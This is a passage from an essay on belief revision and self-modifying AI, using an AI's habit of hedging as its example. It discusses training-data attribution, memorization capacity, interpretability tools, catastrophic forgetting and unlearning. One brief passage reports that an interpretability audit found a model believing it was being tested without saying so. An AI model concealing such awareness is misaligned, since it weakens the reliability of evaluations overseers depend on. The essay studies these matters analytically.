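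Doyle finds that revising beliefs with a ranking saves no time over revising them with reasons. If the ranking never changes, revision takes exponential time in the worst case, which is worse than using simple reasons and no better than using reasons that depend on the absence of other beliefs. If the ranking does change and captures everything the reasons would, using it takes about as long as using the reasons, or longer. The second conclusion is conditional because Gärdenfors's theory does not specify how rankings change and Doyle could not calculate the time directly.

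Gärdenfors may still be right that reasons seldom fail, but the consequences of a failure also matter. The agent that Wang and colleagues tested worked from memory and published nothing unsafe until something failed. It then published most of the items further down the chain.

Neither Harman nor Gärdenfors considers that a system can record reasons without having to act on them every time. Doyle notes this option and describes a later design that consults the reasons only when this seems worthwhile. A hardness argument has to rule out such alternatives and, as Millgram observes, also show that the preferred method is itself easy enough.

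### Persistence as a default reason

Doyle points out that people use "conservatism" to mean both persistence and minimal change. Harman's principle of conservatism is based on persistence, and he treats minimal change as a separate rule. A reason maintenance system is already designed to keep its changes small, so only persistence seems to divide the two theories.

Even persistence can go into a system of recorded reasons. Doyle treats the lack of any past sign that a belief is false as itself a reason for the belief. For any belief α, the system adds this entry when it first adopts α:

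(nothing; "α has been directly challenged"; α)

The inlist is empty, so the reason needs no support. The outlist contains the challenge, so the reason stops applying as soon as the system accepts that a challenge has occurred. Entries in the system need not be beliefs, so an AI could also have an entry for its habit of hedging. It would then hedge by default until it accepted that something counted against the habit.

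The entry depends on an absence, so the guarantee of cubic time no longer applies to the system. This may not matter much in practice. If challenges come from outside and do not depend on other defaults, a choice like the one about Anna and Ben never arises.

Anyone who writes the default down must decide which beliefs or habits it covers and what counts as a challenge. One complaint from a user might not be enough to switch off the default for hedging, but a test showing that 99% of the "probably" answers were correct might be. If the default automatically covers every belief, it also covers the belief that an unseen coin landed tails, and Christensen's objection applies again.

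Minimal change is harder to define than persistence. One obvious test counts a change as smaller than another if the beliefs it adds or removes are only some of those the other adds or removes. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott proves that this test does not work for an ideal reasoner who believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose such a reasoner believes that the shop is shut and that Anna is at work, and then learns that the shop is open. Keeping the belief about Anna looks like the smaller change, but it also gives the reasoner a new belief, that the shop is open and Anna is at work, which they would not have gained if they had dropped the belief about Anna. Neither set of changes contains the other. Rott shows that the same holds for any two ways of accepting news that contradicts the reasoner's beliefs, so every revision is minimal by this test.

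Harman avoids the problem by counting explicit beliefs, but the size of a change then depends on which beliefs someone happens to have made explicit.

### The failed mathematics exam

Millgram argues that even if Harman's method were easier, as he claimed, it would not follow that the method is rational. The inference relies on the rule that if a method of revising beliefs is too hard, it is rational to adopt the best of the easier ones. But the rule doesn't limit what counts as too hard.

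Millgram imagines a student, John, who has a mental block about mathematics, thinks badly when he is hungry or flustered, and fails his final exam. In principle, researchers could build a model of John's mind that included the block and the hunger, and it would fail the exam too. The model would show that the right methods were too hard for him. By the rule, the muddled methods he used were then rational for him.

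Researchers could do the same for any failure by anyone, so the rule would make everything anybody does rational. People would be no more rational than clams, and nobody could become more rational by taking a course in game theory.

Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to say where it stops applying. Harman allows for the limits of human memory in general but not for John's hunger, and does not explain why. Millgram doubts that the human species is the right place to stop. Mistakes that nearly everybody makes are still mistakes. The principle that nobody ought to do what they cannot do does not help either. It may be pointless for someone who can't think clearly to try, but this does not make their thinking rational.

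In Millgram's view, whether something is too hard depends on what people want from the person attempting it. A high-school student who gets a college problem by mistake is excused for failing to solve it. Three months later the same student, no more able than before, fails to solve it in a college class, and this time the teacher replies that the student could have started earlier or found a tutor.

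An AI's limits depend even more on other people's choices, because its developer decides how much computing time it may spend examining itself. Finding the source of the hedging might be impossible in an hour but straightforward in a week. If difficulty alone made it rational to keep a habit, a developer could make any bad habit rational by giving the AI too little time to deal with it. A claim that revision is too hard for an AI is therefore incomplete unless it includes the time limit and the reason for that limit.

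Something similar to John's case happened in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where a smaller model edited itself and destroyed its own accuracy. Perhaps the model could not have done better, but the edit was still bad.

### The engineer and the device

Millgram's last objection concerns who is entitled to use a hardness argument. Such arguments came into philosophy from computer science, where they justify design decisions. An engineer would like a device that always gives the right answer, but the exact method takes too long, so the engineer builds in a quick rule that gives wrong answers for a few inputs. The engineer can be perfectly rational in doing this, but the device's wrong answers are still errors. Deciding to tolerate them would make no sense if they weren't.

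People do not design their own minds. They can choose between long and short division and try to acquire good habits, but nobody chose to have a memory that discards the reasons for beliefs. If people had a designer, an argument that the alternative was too difficult might show that the designer was rational, but not that people are rational to keep believing things after losing their reasons. Millgram calls it confused to argue that one's mistakes aren't really mistakes because Mother Nature would have been rational to build them in.

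A self-modifying AI is partly its own engineer. Like a person, it did not choose the training that made it hedge. But once it can change the habit and has considered doing so, leaving the habit in place is a design decision. When Fan and colleagues' model withdrew its edits and left its weights unchanged, it did what an engineer does when none of the available fixes is good enough, although people had chosen the fault and the tools. A hardness argument can therefore show, as it cannot for people, that the AI's own decision to leave the hedging alone was rational, but it cannot show that there is nothing wrong with the hedging.

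The division of roles also affects who is responsible for the fault. Hase and colleagues discuss whether language models are more like agents or like databases. If they are like databases, the people who built them are at fault for any contradictions in their contents. Training for truthfulness makes models somewhat more like agents, though nobody knows how much. A developer who does not let an AI alter its own weights remains its only engineer and is therefore still responsible for the hedging. If the developer lets the AI decide whether to alter them, the AI takes on part of the engineer's role, but the developer is still responsible for having handed over that decision.

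The AI is in one way in a worse position than an engineer examining a faulty calculator, because it has to judge its faults using the same weights that contain them. An AI that hedges everything may well hedge about whether its hedging is a fault.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how badly such an arrangement can go in theory. Their agents can modify themselves at any time, and they discount the future, so that a benefit one step away is worth only a fraction γ of the same benefit now. Earlier work had shown that the ability to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and colleagues considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount ε. By step t, it can have lost as much as

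ε / γᵗ⁻¹

until it has nothing left to lose. The loss grows because the agent judges each choice by its value today. A modification that will do great damage in the distant future looks almost harmless now, so it can fall within the agent's margin of error.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10 in total. Its possible loss reaches 0.1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 67. An agent that always chose perfectly but whose goals were wrong by the same amount could lose at most 0.2, however long it ran. These are worst cases for agents that can change anything about themselves and that no human ever corrects, so they do not predict what would happen to the hedging AI. But they suggest that someone else needs to check an AI's judgment that a fault is tolerable, especially if the AI will make many such decisions in a row.

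### Unsupported and rejected dispositions

Harman's principle permits the AI to keep an unsupported disposition. The principle no longer applies once the disposition is rejected, and then the engineer can justify leaving it in place only by the difficulty of changing it.

At an intermediate stage, the AI has learned that its hedging arose for a bad reason but has not yet judged the habit itself. It might then find that readers of medical answers make better decisions when the answers are hedged. This would give it a new reason to hedge in medicine, much as Feldman had a new reason for his belief about the governor of New York. Or it might find that the hedges only mislead people, in which case it would reject the habit.

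Doyle's notation makes the difference exact. The AI could have two recorded reasons for leaving the hedging alone:

- (nothing; "the hedging has been directly challenged"; leave the hedging alone)
- ("changing it would cost more than it is worth"; nothing; leave the hedging alone)

If the AI only lacks support for its hedging, the default is reason enough to keep the habit, and the AI does not need to know how hard it would be to change. Once the AI has rejected the hedging, the default no longer applies, and the only remaining reason to keep the habit is the estimated difficulty of changing it. That estimate needs its own support. If someone finds an easier way to change the weights, the estimate may no longer hold, and the AI would then have no reason to keep the habit.

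The weights stay the same whether a habit is unsupported or merely tolerated, but the AI should treat the two kinds of habit differently. It can go on using an unsupported habit as it would any other. If it merely tolerates a habit, it has reason to limit the damage in other ways, for example by telling readers that the claims it calls "probably" true have turned out to be right 99% of the time. If it helps to train a successor, it should not pass the habit on just because it has tolerated it, since the successor's weights may be easier to get right from the start.

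The AI also has to remember its verdict. Suppose it decides that the hedging is bad but too hard to remove, and keeps no record of this. When it next reviews its habits, it will find one that it cannot explain and has nothing against. By Harman's principle, it may then keep hedging by default, even though it had earlier judged the hedging to be a fault. A sentence or two recording the verdict and the AI's estimate of how hard removal would be is enough to prevent this. The record doesn't need to include how training produced the hedging.

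## The cost of keeping records and of storage

Harman's argument begins with the premise that people have limited memory and should not fill it with old justifications. The full training text of the example network would fit on a few hard drives, but tracing a particular habit to the parts of the text that produced it takes a lot of computation and often gives inaccurate results.

### Clutter in human memory

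In 2018 the philosopher Jane Friedman made Harman's rule against clutter more exact. Her rule is that people must not believe anything about a subject that is junk for them, however good their evidence is. A subject is junk for someone if having beliefs about it would serve none of their interests. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains the rule this way before arguing against it.

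Suppose someone has excellent evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains their neighbor will take an umbrella to work. They don't care about the umbrella, but someone on the street keeps asking them whether the neighbor will take it. Friedman's rule forbids them to draw the obvious conclusion. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues find this hard to accept, since drawing the conclusion takes almost no effort. If the person wasted anything, they did so by considering the question at all. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues therefore propose instead that people ought not to ask or consider junk questions. They mean this as a recommendation, not a strict prohibition, and it doesn't restrict how people answer a question once it has come up.

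A rule against keeping useless beliefs is even less plausible than a rule against acquiring them. Someone who moved house years ago may still believe that one burner on their old stove ran a little hot. The belief is now useless to them, but there is nothing wrong with keeping it.

Harman's argument depends on old justifications being a burden, and Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that the burden comes from storage space. They suggest that human memory may have plenty of room, and that the speed and accuracy of thinking are a more pressing concern. Some memory researchers believe that people can find what they need quickly only because what they can retrieve is limited. If so, a complete set of justifications would be a burden mainly because it would get in the way of more useful memories. This still supports Harman's conclusion that people cannot be required to keep such records, which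 *Forget and Forgive* (2015) also accepts.

People don't have to choose what to forget or make an effort to forget it, either. The philosopher Michaelian argues that a finite thinker's memory can work well only if it forgets in a certain pattern, and that normal human forgetting comes close to this pattern. The brain may have to work at forgetting, though. According to Knowable Magazine, a growing number of researchers believe that forgetting is partly an active process and not just a failure to find a memory.

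A network with frozen weights keeps a useless habit until someone deliberately removes it. An AI trained to hedge will have the same tendency to hedge after a billion answers as it had after the first, even if nobody has found the hedges useful.

### How much the weights can hold

The example network's 15 trillion tokens of training text fill 60 terabytes at 4 bytes per token, a common size for storing a whole number. Identifying one of 131,072 possible tokens takes only 17 bits, so a tighter format would need about 32 terabytes. Compression can reduce this further. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put a training text of 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes.

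Morris and colleagues also measured how much information weights can hold. They trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a whole sequence takes 704 bits.

A compression program can use a trained model's predictions to store a memorized sequence in fewer bits. If the model gives every token in a 64-token sequence a probability of one half, the program needs one bit per token, or 64 bits instead of 704. The model has then memorized the other 640 bits. The researchers added up these savings over all the sequences and tried larger and larger data sets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences.

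The average capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the example network's 70 billion weights can hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes on file at the usual 16 bits each, but most of those bits don't add to what the network can memorize. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

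Applying this estimate to the example network is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the capacity experiments had only about 20 million weights, 3,500 times fewer than the example network. The estimate is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier measurements. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight in small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test with another family of models on another task and found only about 0.8 bits per weight.

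These figures would give the example network a capacity of between 7 and 35 gigabytes. Even 35 gigabytes is one two-hundredth of the 7 terabytes estimated for the text, so the weights cannot contain a complete record of what shaped them. At 3.6 bits per weight, they have room for one bit for every 60 tokens (about 44 words) of training text, and everything else the network can do must fit in the same space.

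Training on real text seems to discard sources in favor of general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more text than the models could memorize, the models memorized less of individual passages and began to generalize. The researchers also fitted a formula for how accurately a model's loss on a passage can be used to tell whether the passage was in its training data. For models with 100 or more training tokens per weight, the formula predicts that this method is no better than guessing for an average passage. The example network has about 214 tokens per weight. Its weights may well produce the right answer about India's population without any sign of which texts the answer came from.

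### A record outside the network

The record can be kept outside the weights. Three 20-terabyte hard drives could hold all 60 terabytes of text, and the team that built Apertus-70B has already released the model's training data. Nobody can write down every sight and sound that contributed to their beliefs, even in a diary, but a developer can save everything a network learned from. This greatly weakens Harman's claim that there is no room for the original premises.

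In his third step, Harman also mentions the intermediate steps between the premises and the belief. For Apertus-70B, these would be about 1.1 million gradient steps. Saving a 140-gigabyte copy of the weights after each one would take about 154 petabytes, more than 2,500 times as much space as the text. Saving one copy in every thousand would take 154 terabytes. The developer could instead save only the text, its order, the code and the random starting values, and recompute any missing step by rerunning the training. That saves disk space but requires an enormous amount of computation.

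An archive of a network's training data would still lack the links between conclusions and reasons that make Doyle's reason maintenance system useful. For example, it would not record which texts caused the network to hedge.

### Tracing a habit to its training examples

The most direct way to find out whether a passage contributed to a habit is to train the network again without it. Doing this for each passage would require billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the network that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

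influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a passage from the training text and z′ is the output to explain, such as "Water probably boils at 100 °C". The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the passage, the same list of slopes, one for each weight, that training uses.
- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how each slope changes when each weight changes, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the passage's slopes into an estimate of how the weights would have shifted if the passage had counted for slightly less.
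- ∇L(z′) is the gradient for the output. Multiplying its entries by those shifts and adding the results (the ᵀ stands for this operation) gives the effect on the output.

A positive score means that the network would have found the output less likely without the passage.

A network with two weights shows why the Hessian, H, matters. Suppose the slopes are 4 and 1 for the passage, and 2 and 1 for the output. The loss curves sharply along the first weight, with a Hessian value of 8, and gently along the second, with a value of 0.5, and the other entries are zero. Dividing the passage's slopes by these values gives shifts of 0.5 and 2, so the influence is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3, two thirds of it from the second weight. Without the Hessian, the score would be 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9, almost all of it from the first weight. A method that ignores the Hessian can therefore rank passages in the wrong order.

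For the example network, H would have 70 billion rows and 70 billion columns, or 4.9 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. If the developer divides the training text into pieces of 4,096 tokens, there are about 3.7 billion pieces, each with a gradient of 140 gigabytes. To store all the gradients in the same space as the text, a method would have to compress each one by a factor of more than eight million. Computing the gradients also requires running the network forwards and backwards over the whole text, which was most of the computation in training it.

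Once the compressed gradients are on disk, the AI can compare them with the gradient for any output, so tracing a second habit takes much less computation than tracing the first. A full trace might make sense if the AI wanted to review thousands of habits, but hardly if it wanted to review only its hedging.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the work. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a method called LoRIF stores each compressed gradient as a product of smaller tables, and has made it possible to trace influence in networks with 70 billion weights. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids the Hessian by training one copy of the network to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranking the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two. This is simple, but both copies have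 to process every passage again for each new output.

It is harder to establish how accurate such methods are, because nobody knows which passages mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by training two small models, one with and one without all the sentences that their filters matched to a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right. In those cases, a good tracing method should give the removed sentences high scores. They tested a method that ignores the Hessian and two that approximate it, TrackStar and K-FAC.

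The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the relevant construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, but an ordinary keyword search found the relevant training sentences perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35%. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, and the method without the Hessian was consistently the weakest.

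Some of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself". The rankings were less helpful for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Facts are also hard to trace in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

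Repeating all of their experiments, including training the models, would take about 730 hours on one graphics processor. But their largest training text had 5.6 billion tokens, and they traced influence only within samples of about five million sentences. The example network's training text is about 2,700 times as long as their largest, and the network has roughly 200 times as many weights as their largest model. One pass over its text would therefore take around half a million times as much computation as a pass over theirs.

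Hedging would probably be harder to trace than a fact or a grammatical rule. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences. A general habit of caution may come from millions of passages, none of them necessary on its own. The formula estimates the effect of removing a single passage, so it could give each of them a score near zero, even if removing them all would eliminate the habit. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that tracing methods perform worse when training data contain redundant material or distractors. The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to a minimum, which is rarely true of language models. Even the true effect of removing a passage varies with the random choices made in each training run.

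Directing the search at the hedging itself is also difficult. If the AI asks what influenced its answer about boiling water, it may get texts about water. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows the output in the formula to be any behavior measurable as a smooth function of the weights. The AI could use a measure of caution across many answers on varied topics, so that water would no longer dominate the results.

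Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. For instance, a developer who wanted to keep the hedging could choose the method that traced it to careful medical textbooks rather than to raters who disliked confident answers.

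Some habits are much easier to trace if the developer has kept a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning. The AI can run that copy on a few hundred questions and see whether it hedges too. If it doesn't, the habit came from fine-tuning, and the AI has to search only a comparatively small set of examples. The copy takes up 140 gigabytes, but it could be more useful for explaining the hedging than the 60 terabytes of text.

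### Reading a habit from the network

The AI also has to identify its habits before it can trace where they came from. A habit that affects every answer is easy to notice. For example, the AI can detect frequent hedging by answering a thousand questions and counting the hedges. But a habit that appears only in rare situations may not show up in any practical test, and finding it may require looking inside the network.

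Many interpretability researchers once hoped to explain the internal workings of neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had shifted its attention from this goal to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made the change because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult and it increasingly needed to investigate misbehavior in current models. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The hedging AI therefore cannot expect a complete inventory of its dispositions, however many resources it commits.

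*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to partially read a network by turning its internal activity into ordinary text. One extra copy of the network learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and a second learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. For the example network, the two copies would add another 140 billion weights, which would also need training.

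Tools that use fewer resources give less detail. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the "J++ lens", which picks out concepts that the network is using at each layer. It needs only one fixed table of multipliers per layer, which would be 80 tables for the example network. Both tools read the network's state at one point in one text. A disposition is a tendency across many texts, so the AI would have to collect many readings and work out what they had in common. Lindsey thinks tools that translate internal activity into text are promising but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

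The AI could use even fewer resources by reading its own written reasoning, but that reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about reading a network's internals. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of a model with 32 billion weights that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that most neurons can be described concisely and their responses predicted. If these results hold up, reading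 a network could take much less work. But a list of what each neuron does would not be a list of dispositions, because a habit such as hedging may depend on many neurons at once.

### Whether an idle habit takes up room

Clutter matters if it leaves less room for useful things. A habit that a network never uses may not take up space the way old receipts do in a drawer.

A feature is something a network represents internally, such as the fact that a text is in French. One might expect a layer that works with 1,000 numbers to have room for 1,000 features, one for each number. According to the theory of superposition, networks can represent more features than this by letting them overlap. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features, and uses these combinations:

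| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for a feature by multiplying the layer's two numbers by the two numbers for that feature and adding the results. If only caution is present, the layer contains 1 and 0. The check gives 1 for caution and −0.5 for each of the other features. If the network treats negative results as zero, the overlap does no harm.

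If the text is both cautious and French, the layer contains 0.5 and 0.87, the sum of the two combinations. The checks for caution and French then each give about 0.5, half of what they should. Storing the extra feature causes this error only when two features are present together. If each is present in 1% of tokens, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 tokens. The overlaps can also be much smaller in a layer with more numbers. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the example.

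A disposition that is almost never active would therefore take up very little room. But the AI hedges every answer, so any overlap between caution and another feature would matter whenever that other feature was present. Even so, removing caution would not immediately help the remaining features. French and arithmetic would still have the same combinations and would interfere with each other unless further training moved them apart.

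Cammarata argues that networks do not pack unrelated things together like this, and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence from image models. In experiments with versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller versions used broader concepts. A small model might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. On this view, lack of room makes a network less discriminating. A small network might have a single tendency towards caution, while a larger one could be cautious about a doubtful diagnosis but not about the boiling point of water. An unneeded habit could then still take up neurons that the network would otherwise have for finer distinctions.

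Whichever view is right, removing the hedging would not reduce the computation needed to run an ordinary dense network. Such a network uses all of its weights for every token, which for the example network means about 70 billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. If a change sets some of the weights to zero, the network still multiplies by them. If the habit depended on only 140 weights, as the looping did in *A Bias in Disguise*, even skipping them would save only two billionths of the work.

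Larger savings require removing whole neurons or layers, or skipping many calculations at once. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's results and reports that dropping the weakest 92% of neuron responses raised the loss by only 2.9% in a type of network that runs only some of its parts for each token. This suggests that much of a network's activity is dispensable for any given token. But a different part may be dispensable for the next token, so the result doesn't identify any habit to delete.

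The hedging takes extra computation because it adds words. If hedges add five tokens to each answer, the example network performs about 700 billion more operations each time. Removing the habit would save those operations but would not make the network smaller.

### When clutter is a reason to remove something

Harman uses the rule against clutter to defend keeping beliefs, but the rule could also require people to drop useless ones. If Friedman's rule applied to what people already believe, the former owner of the stove would have to forget about the burner, and an AI would have to remove every disposition that no longer served a purpose. This would be a bad policy for dispositions in the weights, because an idle one takes up little room and doesn't make the network more expensive to run, while removing it takes work and may damage other abilities.

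The rule makes more sense for memory outside the network. Many AI agents keep written notes and search them for each new task. Suppose an agent retrieves ten notes, three of which describe software its users no longer have. Those three take the place of notes that might have helped, and they may mislead the agent. Deleting them takes almost no effort and leaves the other notes unchanged. An AI may therefore have good reason to prune its notes while leaving its weights alone. A developer who wants a smaller network that is cheaper to run may also prune the weights, but the aim then is to remove many neurons, not one habit.

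The rule that Balcerak Jackson and colleagues prefer, against asking junk questions, would excuse the AI from investigating most of its idle habits, but not from asking whether the hedging is a good habit, because readers use the hedges to judge how far to trust its answers. The AI can judge the habit without knowing which training passages produced it, so for that purpose a costly search for them through 15 trillion tokens could well be junk. The search would not be junk if the developer were about to train a successor on the same text and wanted to know which passages to leave out.

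## The damage a change does to everything else

Suppose the AI has judged that its hedging misleads readers and has collected training examples that would remove it. Training on them could still be a mistake if it made the AI worse at translation or arithmetic. People rarely face this problem, since someone who learns that a shop has moved does not risk forgetting how to swim. A network might lose unrelated skills because it uses the same weights for hedging as for everything else it does.

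### How training on one task changes another

Call answering without hedges task A, and translation task B. One gradient step on A changes each weight by −η times A's slope for that weight. A small change in a weight changes B's loss by about the size of the change multiplied by B's slope. Adding this up over all the weights gives

change in B's loss ≈ −η × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two slopes for each weight, then add the results.

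Take a network with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of (3, 1) for A. The step lowers A's own loss by about 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 1. Its effect on B depends on B's gradient:

| B's gradient | Dot product with (3, 1) | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −6 + 1 = −5 | rises by 0.5 |
| (1, −3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | none |
| (2, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | falls by 0.7 |

Entanglement can therefore hurt or help. Both tasks use both weights in all three rows, but training the AI not to hedge makes its translations worse only in the first.

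Random directions in a space with many dimensions barely overlap. For two random gradients in the example network, the typical overlap would be about four millionths. If abilities used the weights in unrelated ways, changing one would hardly affect the others, so serious damage to one ability from a change to another suggests that the two have something in common.

The formula holds only for small steps. After thorough training, B's loss is close to a minimum and its slopes are close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no harm. But a longer step in almost any direction raises the loss. If B's loss has a curvature of 2 along each weight, the step above, which moves the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, raises B's loss by ½ × 2 × (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1. A step twice as long raises it by 0.4.

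Fine-tuning real models can improve or worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on seven tasks each, then ran each of the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated tests. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 stayed in between. Although the average doesn't show it, 13 of the 14 models had a score that collapsed on at least one test. For example, training the larger model on medical questions drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematics. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

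The number of changed weights and the amount of change in each layer are both poor guides to a change's effects. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for the components that models rely on to judge sentiment, answer questions and translate. The layers that fine-tuning changed most were generally not the ones with the most important components. Fine-tuning on one task could make a model worse at another when the two relied on many of the same components.

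### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have long assumed that entangled knowledge is harder to remove without damaging other knowledge. Earlier tests varied the data or the removal method, but *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) varied the network.

The experiment used six models with 254 million weights each, trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. One model had ordinary training. The other five used selective gradient masking, which steers chosen knowledge into a small reserved group of weights, for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training steps, or for all of them. Biology became more separate from other subjects on three measures of the models' internal activity as the share of masked steps grew, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

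The researchers then tried to remove biology from every model in three ways:

- Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text badly and other text well.
- Weight divergence regularization trains the model on other text while pushing its weights as far as possible from their starting values.
- Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activity on biology text towards random directions, and holds its activity on other text in place.

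The models were compared once their loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that they gave the correct next token about two thirds of its former probability. The damage, measured as the rise in loss on other text, was about 4 times as large in the ordinary model as in the most separated models under gradient ascent, 1.3 times as large under weight divergence, and 4 times as large under misdirection.

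This is good evidence that entanglement causes damage, because the data and the removal methods were the same throughout. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that they could not change entanglement alone, so the special training may have altered other properties of the models. The result for weight divergence is also weak, since the margins of error overlap, and under misdirection the model with only 20% special training did about as well as the most separated ones.

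Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, were harder to protect, partly because the removal methods did not train on these subjects. Separation still reduced the damage to them about fourfold under gradient ascent, but it made no clear difference under misdirection.

The example network has about 275 times as many weights as these models. Hedging, unlike biology, occurs in answers about every subject, so a developer might find it much harder to separate from the rest.

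Even so, the hedging AI's habit may be possible to change safely even if it is entangled. Misdirection did about a hundredth of the damage that weight divergence did, a much larger difference than any that separation made. The choice of method may therefore matter more than how entangled the habit is, although a method can look harmless because it hides knowledge without removing it.

### Editing facts

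Researchers who edit single facts in a model usually treat each one as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. They adjust the weights until the model gives a new object for the same subject and relation, then check whether they also changed answers that should have stayed the same.

It is often unclear which other answers an edit should change. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't specify which. If the model then changes its answer about Obama's nationality, nobody can say whether this is damage or a proper consequence. The hedging AI faces a similar problem. Training it on the boiling point of water might also make it more confident about the melting point of ice, which is the intended effect, or about doubtful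 diagnoses, which is damage.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, avoided this difficulty by using largely unrelated facts. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts that it already knew and 8,000 that it didn't. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, this accuracy stayed stable, so the damage came from learning them and not from fine-tuning itself.

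A lack of room does not seem to explain why the new facts damaged the old ones. To test this explanation, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts with random identifiers lowered accuracy on real facts by at most 4 points, whereas a million with realistic names lowered it by 39. A lack of room should have caused similar damage in both cases.

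Two intermediate kinds of name, with one or two pieces replaced by bits of identifier, showed that the damage depends on the degree of similarity. These are the results for 10,000 invented facts of each kind:

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model before training | Fall in accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
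| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The interference formula helps to explain this. Kaplan and colleagues treat the network's store of facts as a table that links a list of numbers for each subject to a list for each answer. For facts stored in this way, the dot product of two gradients splits into two factors:

effect on an old fact = η × (effect of the new answer) × (overlap between the two subjects)

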